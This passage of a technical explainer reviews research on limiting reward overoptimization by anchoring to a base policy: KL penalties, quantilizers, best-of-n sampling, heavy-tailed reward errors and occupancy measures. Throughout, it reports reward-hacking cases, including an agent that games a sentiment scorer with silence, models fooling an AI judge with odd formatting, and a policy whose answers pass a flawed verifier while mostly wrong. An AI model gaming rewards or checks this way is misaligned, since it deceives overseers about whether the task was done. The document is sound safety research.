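Typical temperatures for language models are far too low for this cap to help. With β at 0.03, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, a reward range of one point allows a ratio of about 3 × 10^14. If the reward has no upper limit, there is no cap. The cap also applies only to the exact optimum, which a training run may not reach.

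### Where best-of-n sampling fits

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It requires no further training and, much like a quantilizer, limits how much more likely any output can become. It can return an output a only if at least one of the n draws produced it, which happens with probability at most nπ0(a). No output therefore becomes more than n times as likely, so expected harm is at most n times that of the base policy.

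With n = 10, the kettle agent would take the exploit 0.1% of the time, the same as the quantilizer with q = 0.1. But it would still do the ordinary job 35% of the time, because that is how often all ten draws would be the ordinary job. Its expected true utility would be 1.55, compared with 1.90 for the quantilizer. With n = 10,000, it would take the exploit 63% of the time.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had given as the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the same output is unlikely to come up twice.

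In that case, a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to about 60,000 samples, so the one-in-a-million event could have a probability of up to 6%. This is closer to the quantilizer's 2.2% than to the 76% that a KL limit alone allows.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n samples beats a single sample from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as scored by the proxy. Going from 10 samples to 100 raises this limit from 91% to 99%, but also raises the cap on harm tenfold.

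Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assumed instead that the proxy's average squared error under the base policy is at most some ε². They proved that best-of-n does well under strong conditions if n is tuned, but that its true reward falls once n passes a critical value. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the proxy reward kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly explains that best-of-n can fail because the proxy may be accurate only on typical outputs, so it subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical ones.

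Huang and colleagues focus on C, the average likelihood ratio under the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy can overstate the new policy's expected reward by at most √(Cε²). They proved that no method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, however many samples it draws.

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm penalizes C directly, whereas a KL penalty uses the average logarithm of the ratio. This penalizes rare outputs much more heavily. If C is at most exp(10), or about 22,000, which is its value for a quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats, a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of √(0.000001 × 22,000), or about 15%. Huang and colleagues proved that their algorithm doesn't get worse as n grows, and its accuracy on GSM8K held up where that of best-of-n declined.

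### Is a quantilizer only a maximizer with a short message?

One objection to quantilizers is based on a comparison with a perfect maximizer that can send only a short message, which picks one item from a fixed list of 1/q random samples from the base policy. The message needs log2(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. One of the samples will probably be in the top fraction q, so the maximizer does about as well as the quantilizer. The objection is that safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it inadequate, so quantilizers should be inadequate too.

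The equivalence is roughly right, but the objection omits what the message selects from. Twenty bits are enough to pick one of about a million items. With a uniform base policy, those items could be short computer programs, one of which might do great damage, and the objection succeeds because the maximizer can select that program. If the items are instead replies that the kettle shop's staff might write, the maximizer can only pick the highest-scoring of about a million human replies.

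That could still be too much freedom. If one in a million of the base policy's replies would be disastrous and also score highest, a list of 2^20 replies has a 65% chance of containing at least one. With 14 bits, the list has 16,384 replies and the chance is 1.6%. Each extra bit doubles the cap on harm, starting from a level set by the base policy. Whether a limit on output length is safe therefore depends on the base policy as well as the number of bits.

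The list must also be independent of the maximizer. If the agent could influence which samples went into it, the cap would no longer hold.

### Carey's experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, all small by current standards. In each task, the base policy came from recorded human play, and the proxy reward had a known flaw.

| Task | Recorded attempts | Proxy reward | True utility | What the maximizer did |
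|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Moving forward and staying up | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To make a quantilizer, he ranked the recordings by proxy reward, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared quantilizers with several values of q against imitation of all the recordings and against reinforcement learning on the proxy.

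The maximizer got a high proxy reward and a low true utility in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it in all three. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers, so the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong for those two tasks.

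The pattern didn't follow the theory either. Only Video Pinball met the condition for the guarantee, because its hidden part is a penalty and so can't be positive. Yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey's explanation is that people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to do better at the real task. The proxy was a good guide within the range of human play and failed only outside it, which is the situation that suits a quantilizer.

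The amount of data may also have mattered. The top 1% of the recordings is 38 attempts for Hopper but about four games for Video Pinball, which is very little for training a network.

None of the trained networks was an exact quantilizer. Carey noted that they had only samples from the base policy and only approximated the top fraction, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them. In Hopper, the controller also averaged the predicted movements at each joint instead of sampling one. If half the players push a joint forwards and half push it backwards, the average is to keep it still, which no player did and the 1/q cap doesn't cover.

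## When does the anchor fail?

The guarantees for anchors assume that the base policy is the trusted policy itself, but people usually can't use that policy directly. A shop, for example, has records of what its staff did but not the probabilities behind their choices, so it trains a model to imitate them and uses that model as π0. An agent can stay close to the imitation and still do things the staff would never do.

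### An imitation of a trusted policy

Suppose the staff never offer gift cards, but the imitator, having seen a limited number of chats, gives the offer a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, and the staff's divergence from the imitator is only −log 0.999, or 0.001 nats. However, the agent's divergence from the staff is infinite. Cohen and colleagues proved this with a similar example of biased coins. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third without being close to each other.

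Training an imitator reduces KL(staff‖imitator), which heavily penalizes leaving out things the staff do but hardly penalizes giving small probabilities to things they don't do. But the agent's safety depends on KL(agent‖staff).

Cohen and colleagues showed how an agent could exploit these small probabilities. They considered an ideal imitator that takes into account every computer program that could have produced the staff's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, such as the first complaint of 2030, and then starts maximizing the proxy reward. The records fit both programs equally well, because the event isn't in them. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. When the event happens, the agent can therefore switch to maximizing the proxy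 reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of only about Δ log 2 nats. If the switch takes 20 bits to describe, the total is about 14 nats, however long the agent then runs.

Adding more records barely helps. As records accumulate, events that have never happened take longer to describe, which raises the penalty for the switch. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of the shortest such description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compared this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

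#### The silent teacher

No one can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a chat of 256 tokens, and Mixtral played the student. A second model scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 by how positive they sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. The base policy was Mixtral playing the teacher. Each agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole chat.

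With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the chat. Each change used up the budget mostly at the start, because Mixtral tends to continue any pattern in its context. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget on the same strategy and had moderate success.

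GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of chats and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

If an agent is within 10 nats of a policy and does something nearly every time, the policy must do it at least once in about 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So although the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral, it was probably more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates.

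The experiment supports the claim that imitators assign some probability to simple, inhuman behaviour and that reward training finds it. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general. As the researchers acknowledged, silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward.

#### A different distance, or a more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues also considered total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. They proved that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximize the expected proxy reward become more likely, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. With a limit of 0.1, the kettle agent would move ten percentage points of probability from the ordinary job to the gift-card offer, giving an expected true utility of −9. It would do this even if the staff had never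 made the offer, whereas a KL limit would then rule the offer out.

Their remedy keeps the KL limit but makes the imitator pessimistic. A pessimistic imitator considers a set of models that could plausibly describe the staff, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose one model assigns 90% to repairing and 10% to refunding, and another assigns 70% and 30%. The imitator then repairs with probability 70%, refunds with probability 10%, and asks a person what to do with the remaining probability of 20%.

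If the staff's real policy is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the staff do. The agent then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it does from the staff, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the staff. Requests for help also become rare, because the sum over all time of the cube of their probability is finite. But nobody has a practical way to build this imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggested that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they were reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

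The anchor can also fail when the base policy is overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose base policies were neural networks trained on a few demonstrations. The networks became more confident away from the demonstrations, meaning that the spread of their action distributions shrank when it should have grown. For two bell-shaped policies with the same spread σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². A difference of one unit gives a divergence of 0.5 nats when σ is 1, and 5,000 nats when σ is 0.01. The penalty therefore held the robot most tightly to the network's predictions where they were worst.

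Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data, and their robots learned much better. But their aim was faster learning. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' theorem also exploits wide uncertainty in new situations, where Cohen and colleagues' imitator would ask for help instead of letting the agent experiment.

### Proxy rewards with extreme errors

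Even a perfect base policy does not remove errors in the proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy as true utility plus an error and asked how the error is distributed under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kx) with k > 0. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, policies within any KL budget above zero can achieve arbitrarily high expected proxy reward.

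The proof uses a policy that makes extreme scores just likely enough to raise the average. Suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so its average is 2. Under the new policy, the error exceeds some high threshold t with probability 10/t, and the policy otherwise behaves like the base policy.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, base policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Average error, new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
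|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 22.0 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 22.0 | 0.00015 |

The average error rises about elevenfold while the divergence falls towards zero. If errors are independent of true utility, the agent earns a much higher proxy reward but does no better at the real task. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

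With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same construction requires a KL divergence of close to 10 nats at high thresholds. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises expected true utility without limit when errors and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for an agent whose true utility ends up near the base policy's. The more serious danger is that harm may be heavy-tailed, in which case the same construction lets average harm grow without limit while KL divergence stays tiny. A quantilizer caps expected harm however heavy the tail, but it can still be useless. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavy tail, an agent that samples from the outputs scoring above a threshold gets expected true utility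 that returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises.

#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Reward models supply the proxy reward when people train language models on human preferences. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

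Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chat model would write it with probability about e^(−1340). Raising that probability to 1% would increase the KL divergence from the chat model by 13.35 nats and the average score by about 0.02.

These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a threat for these two models. They don't establish that the errors are independent of true utility, and the researchers thought they probably aren't. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the low-divergence policies it describes. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

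*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1. The Rényi divergence of order 2, for example, is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio, and it is about 4.6 nats at every threshold in the table above. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the inflation of the proxy reward when the tails are sub-Weibull. Such tails can be heavier than exponential, but the 1/t² tail in the example is too heavy to qualify.

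### Small departures that add up

If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each step of a five-step chat separately, the tenfold caps multiply. A particular sequence of five actions can then become 100,000 times as likely as under the base policy, so a fraud that the staff would commit once in a million chats could happen in one chat in ten. A quantilizer that ranked whole chats with q = 0.1 would limit the fraud to at most one chat in 100,000. To get the same cap when choosing steps separately, the shop would have to set q to 0.63 for each step.

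KL divergence also adds up across tokens, so an average of 0.1 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 200 tokens, which was enough for the silent teacher. Cohen and colleagues tried longer chats with the same total budget, which lowered the average per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the chat came after the switch. They advised developers to consider the total rather than the average.

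A strict limit on each token doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the token that starts a bad pattern has a base probability of 1 in 22,000. A budget of 10 nats for the whole chat lets the agent choose that token with certainty, while a limit of 0.1 nats per token holds its probability to about 2%. But if the pattern could start at any of 200 positions, a 2% chance at each gives a 98% chance that it starts at least once. Once it has started, the base policy itself may continue it.

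The usual training penalty charges the agent for each nat of divergence from the base policy but doesn't limit the total. Cohen and colleagues had difficulty choosing the size of this penalty. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They redesigned the network so that its divergence couldn't exceed a set limit.

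### Similar actions, different outcomes

In a long task, actions that look almost normal at every step can still lead to abnormal results. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulation in which a program doses insulin for a patient with diabetes. The proxy reward penalizes the cost of insulin, so the trained agent gives slightly less than the base policy each time, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

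They proposed measuring departure by the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t 1{s_t = s and a_t = a}].

The sum runs over time steps t, the indicator 1{…} is 1 when the agent is in situation s and takes action a, and γ is below 1, so later steps count for less. If the base policy rarely leaves a patient with dangerous glucose levels, an agent that often does so has a very different occupancy measure, even if its doses look ordinary.

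A small KL limit on the whole task would also keep the outcomes close to the base policy's, since the patient's body turns doses into glucose levels the same way under both policies. But the benchmark task can last 5,760 steps, so a total limit of 10 nats would allow an average of only 0.0017 nats per step.

#### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with true utility is r > 0 in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow under normal human driving. But an agent controlling a few cars can raise average speed by blocking the motorway's on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do, and the correlation then breaks down.

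Let G be the policy's gain in true utility over the base policy and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Their theorem states that

G ≥ (1/r) × [G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² is the average likelihood ratio between the two occupancy measures, minus 1. The theorem also requires the policy to avoid anything that the base policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalties on actions alone can't, in general, give a bound of this kind.

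The kettle example has a single decision, so its occupancy measure is just the policy. The correlation between stars and true utility is 0.19. For the quantilizer with q = 0.1, χ² is 9, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.27 in true utility. The actual gain is 0.81.

The anchor can fail because the shop has to estimate r. A sample of 1,000 complaints has a 90% chance of containing no gift-card offer. In that case the estimated correlation would be 1, because stars and true utility agree perfectly on the other two actions. Under the theorem, the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − r²), so the shop would set it to zero.

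#### Results in five simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with several penalties and reported each penalty's median true reward at its best strength. Higher is better throughout.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
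| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | not tested separately |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the disasters in every task, but in the insulin task it couldn't improve on the base policy, because any penalty strong enough to prevent the drift also prevented useful changes. The occupancy penalty prevented the drift and still allowed useful changes. However, the researchers needed the true reward to find the best strength for each penalty, and a designer wouldn't know it.

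Occupancy penalties are also harder to apply. The divergence can't be computed directly for large tasks, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's experience from the base policy's and estimated the likelihood ratio from its output. For a chatbot that gives one reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The researchers expected them to differ as developers train language models to hold long conversations and use tools.

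### A base policy that is unsafe or weak

An anchor limits how far a policy moves from the base policy, but not in which direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which a program, the verifier, accepts some wrong answers, which the paper calls hacks. If the trained policy's KL divergence from the base policy is K, its probability of a hack can be at most √(K/2) higher or lower than the base policy's.

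Suppose 30% of the base model's answers are hacks, 30% are correct, and the verifier rejects the other 40%. Keeping hacks below 40% by this bound requires K to be at most 0.02. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the researchers' bound on K then requires a β of 20. The best policy at that β raises the share of accepted answers from 60% to only 61%, so the guarantee prevents almost all learning.

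Moya and colleagues also proved that no method that relies only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. However the accepted answers divide into correct ones and hacks, swapping the labels would leave the record unchanged, so an update that removes hacks under one labelling would remove correct answers under the other. A KL penalty doesn't depend on the labels either, so the result also applies to it.

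Their remedy is to have someone check a sample of the accepted answers. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, with a verifier that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They then added a correction that makes wrong answers caught by the checks less likely and is designed not to slow the growth in accepted answers. This raised accuracy to 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

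The model began with equal shares of correct answers and hacks. The exact optimum under a KL penalty would have kept these shares equal, because both kinds of answer earn the same reward. That would have been much better than 2.2%, but half the accepted answers would still have been wrong.

#### A base policy that is safe because it does little

Some base policies are safe mainly because they rarely achieve anything. Suppose 99.9% of a base policy's plans do nothing of interest, and half of the remaining 0.1% are harmful. Only 0.05% of its plans are then harmful. But if the interesting plans score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses only from them, so half of what it does is harmful. The 1/q guarantee still holds, since 1,000 × 0.05% is 50%. A person who keeps asking the base policy for plans until one looks interesting faces the same 50% chance of harm. Whether a base policy is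 suitable for ambitious work therefore depends on how safe it is when it does something useful.

#### A base policy that performs badly

A harmless base policy can also perform too poorly for anchoring to work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested divergence penalties on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks with weak base policies, such as one that imitated a few expert demonstrations. These base policies were too weak for any of the penalties to succeed.

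Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method uses the base policy as a comparison instead of a constraint. They train an agent on the proxy reward, collect judgments of whether the agent's run or the base policy's is better, and use those judgments to learn a correction to the proxy. The correction mostly lowers rewards that the proxy set too high. After several rounds, the agents did better than the base policy in all four tasks, and the method matched or beat competing methods even with a randomly initialized base policy. But the researchers simulated the judgments from the true reward, while real people would have to recognize the better run themselves.

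### What the anchor costs, and what might replace it

As of 2026, the KL penalty was still the most popular way to limit overoptimization in training from human feedback, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some developers have dropped it on tasks where a program checks the answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed proxy without fixing the proxy.

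Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried to repair the reward model by adjusting it to give low scores to the outputs that best-of-64 sampling picks, while still agreeing with the human comparisons in its training data. Those outputs therefore keep high scores only if the data support them. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarize Reddit posts, and another model judged its summaries against human ones.

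| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The last row shows that a policy can be very far from its base policy and still be good, so an anchor excludes some good policies. However, the pessimistic reward without an anchor beat the ordinary reward with one by only 0.6 points, though it led by 98.3 to 91.8 on a task of writing positive film reviews. Xu and colleagues tested only small models and a fixed set of comparisons. At 114 nats, the anchor's guarantees are no longer useful, so safety depends entirely on the repaired reward.

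Another approach steers training towards flatter maxima of the proxy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the model greatly changes its score. In one example, a model learned to fool an AI judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. To favour flatter maxima, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of expected reward. It uses no base policy. The table gives percentages of wins or correct answers.

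| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| School mathematics, checked by rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| School mathematics, checked by rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| School mathematics, checked by an AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

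The KL penalty lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points when fixed rules checked the answers, but it kept the larger one from failing when the checker was easy to exploit. How much an anchor helps therefore depends heavily on how easily the model can exploit the reward.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested "reference resets", which keep the KL penalty but regularly replace the base policy with the current one. On summaries, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as scored by a larger reward model. But resets also let the model drift further from any policy that people had reason to trust. In theory, the best policy after i rounds is the same as with a fixed anchor and β divided by i. For the kettle agent, ten rounds at β = 2 are equivalent to a fixed anchor at β = 0.2, where the agent takes the exploit 95% of the time.

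The gradient penalty can also miss wrong answers, because some may lie on flat maxima. Moya and colleagues point out that if a verifier accepts everything, the gradient is zero and the correction vanishes. The gift-card offer could be a milder case, since customers would probably give it five stars almost however it was worded.

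## What happened when both were used to train language models?

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained the same language models with either an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. A well-tuned KL penalty kept training stable. On the smaller model, the entropy bonus did about as well as training with neither term. On the larger model, no run with the entropy bonus beat the starting model.

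### The Pythia experiments

The experiments trained two models from the open Pythia family, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the proxy reward. Every run used RLOO, an algorithm much like GRPO that compares each summary's reward with the average reward of the other summaries for the same post. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the trained models' summaries against reference summaries.

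With the KL penalty, a summary y earned

r(y) − β [log π(y) − log π0(y)],

and with the entropy bonus it earned

r(y) − (β/|y|) log π(y),

where |y| is the number of tokens. Apart from the division by length, the second formula is the first without β log π0(y), the part that depends on the base policy. So the experiment comes close to measuring what that part contributes.

| Model | Added term | Learning rate | Result |
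|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | KL penalty, well tuned | 10^−6 | Strong |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10^−6 | Overoptimized at every coefficient |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10^−7 | Win rates of about 50–55% in well-behaved runs |
| 1B | None (coefficient of zero) | 10^−7 | Win rate of about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty, well tuned | 10^−6 | Strong |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10^−7 or 5 × 10^−8 | Overoptimized in every run |

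The learning rate sets the size of each update. Comparing the third and fourth rows suggests that the small learning rate, rather than the entropy bonus, explains most of the 1B model's success relative to the 30–35% of comparisons it won before this training. Even the small rate wasn't enough for the 2.8B model, although the KL runs took the same number of steps at 20 times the lowest learning rate in the table.

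Entropy fell and then settled in the runs that went well, and it rose in the runs that overoptimized. Çağatan and Akgün concluded that entropy worsens reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well. But the pattern is only a correlation, and drifting into odd text may itself raise entropy by making what comes next harder to predict. They also tried penalizing entropy, which prevented overoptimization in the 1B model at a learning rate of 10^−6, where the entropy bonus had always failed. With the 2.8B model, the penalty was either so strong that learning stalled or so weak that the model overoptimized anyway.

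They also tracked each policy's divergence from the base policy. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the divergence grew at first and then rose very slowly. With the entropy bonus, it kept growing almost linearly. The two model sizes ended at nearly the same divergence, but the 1B model was still good while the 2.8B model had collapsed, so no single divergence value separates safe policies from collapsed ones. The KL penalty also needed careful tuning. One KL run overoptimized, and only its coefficient differed from that of a successful run.

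The researchers tested whether the larger model overoptimized because its update steps were too big. At the lowest learning rate, they tightened the clipping limit on each update from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, and the model still overoptimized.

The experiment used small models, one task and an AI judge, and the two coefficients aren't on the same scale because of the length division. The result is strong evidence that an entropy bonus can't replace an anchor in this setting, but weaker evidence that the bonus is harmful.

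### An offline method with no reference model

The researchers were puzzled that Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) trains language models well without any base policy. They showed that it is a form of maximum entropy training.

SimPO is an offline method. It learns from a fixed set of answer pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other, and the model never generates answers of its own during training. The derivation starts from the solution for the entropy bonus, π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α), and rearranges it to give the reward:

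r(y) = α log π(y) + a constant.

The standard model of human preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Training can then fit α log π(y₁) − α log π(y₂) directly to people's choices. SimPO sets α to β/|y| and adds a target margin by which the preferred answer's score must exceed the other's. The match to this formula is exact when both answers have the same length. Starting from the KL solution instead gives Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular offline method that, unlike SimPO, uses a base policy.

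To explain why the same objective works offline but fails online, Çağatan and Akgün suggested that the fixed data and the margin partly replace the anchor. In a DPO run, the base policy's contribution to each comparison stayed within a narrow range, so a constant margin might be a fair substitute for it.

When they trained the 1B model with SimPO at a learning rate of 10^−6, every run overoptimized, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO did much better at 2 × 10^−7. DPO can also overoptimize, even though it is anchored to a base policy. They concluded that for offline methods a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimization. This doesn't apply to their online runs, where removing the anchor made results worse.

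### Separate weights for entropy and the base policy

A KL penalty contains an entropy bonus and a log-probability part, normally with the same weight. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gave them separate weights, because they wanted models to produce more varied answers. They kept β for the log-probability part and made α the total weight on entropy, so that α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty. The solution is

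π(y) ∝ π0(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α).

The main example is a question on which 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. Under the standard preference model, the two answers' rewards differ by log 4. If the base policy is neutral, an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives odds of 4^10 to 1, so the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Raising α to 0.5 lowers this to 94%, and at α = 1 the model matches the population at 80%.

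Slocum and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the KL penalty. The formula suggests that the small coefficient is at least as responsible, since an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would also give 80%. Separate weights make it possible to reach 80% without pulling the model so hard towards its base policy.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with an offline version of this method and compared it with DPO. When they raised DPO's token temperature to 1.4 after training, its short stories about a doctor contained non-words and fragments of computer code. This method with α/β = 2 produced similar variety with far fewer errors. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, it gave a better trade-off than DPO with raised temperature. It also beat more refined sampling methods in six of the nine.

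Variety helped most when the model had many attempts at hard problems. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts each, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10% and matched DPO's result with only 84. In slides on the work, Slocum and colleagues noted that 30–40% of DPO's samples were duplicates. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Quality fell when α was very large, though the answers never became mostly nonsense.

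This large entropy weight didn't cause the collapse seen in the Pythia runs, possibly because, unlike in those runs, training was offline and the objective still contained the base policy. But the exponent β/α quickly weakens the base policy's influence as α grows relative to β. The kettle shop's staff choose the ordinary job over the gift-card offer by 9,000 to 1. At α/β = 2, the base policy's contribution to the odds shrinks to 95 to 1, and at 11, the highest ratio in the experiments, it shrinks to about 2.3 to 1, which would remove nearly all of the staff's reluctance. The experiments measured quality, variety and calibration, so they provide little evidence about how a model would treat an exploit with a high proxy reward.

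### Which recipes keep the penalty

Many developers have stopped using a fixed anchor when training reasoning models and agents. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on training language models, Lambert says the KL penalty to a reference model is disappearing from recipes for agents that use tools. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

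The usual argument for the penalty is that it keeps the model where a learned reward is still valid, which matters less when a program checks the final answer. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues on these grounds that the penalty may be unnecessary and may hold the model back, and that removing it saves the memory needed for a second model. Lambert says that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization. But a model can still exploit a verifier that accepts wrong answers, as happened in the digit-replacement experiment.

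*GLM-5* (2026), a report on the large open-weight model of the same name, says the developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". For general conversation, where no program can check the answer, they combined fixed rules, learned reward models and language models acting as judges. They noted that the reward models were efficient but easier to hack than the judges, which were noisier. They also added answers written by human experts to keep the style from becoming formulaic.

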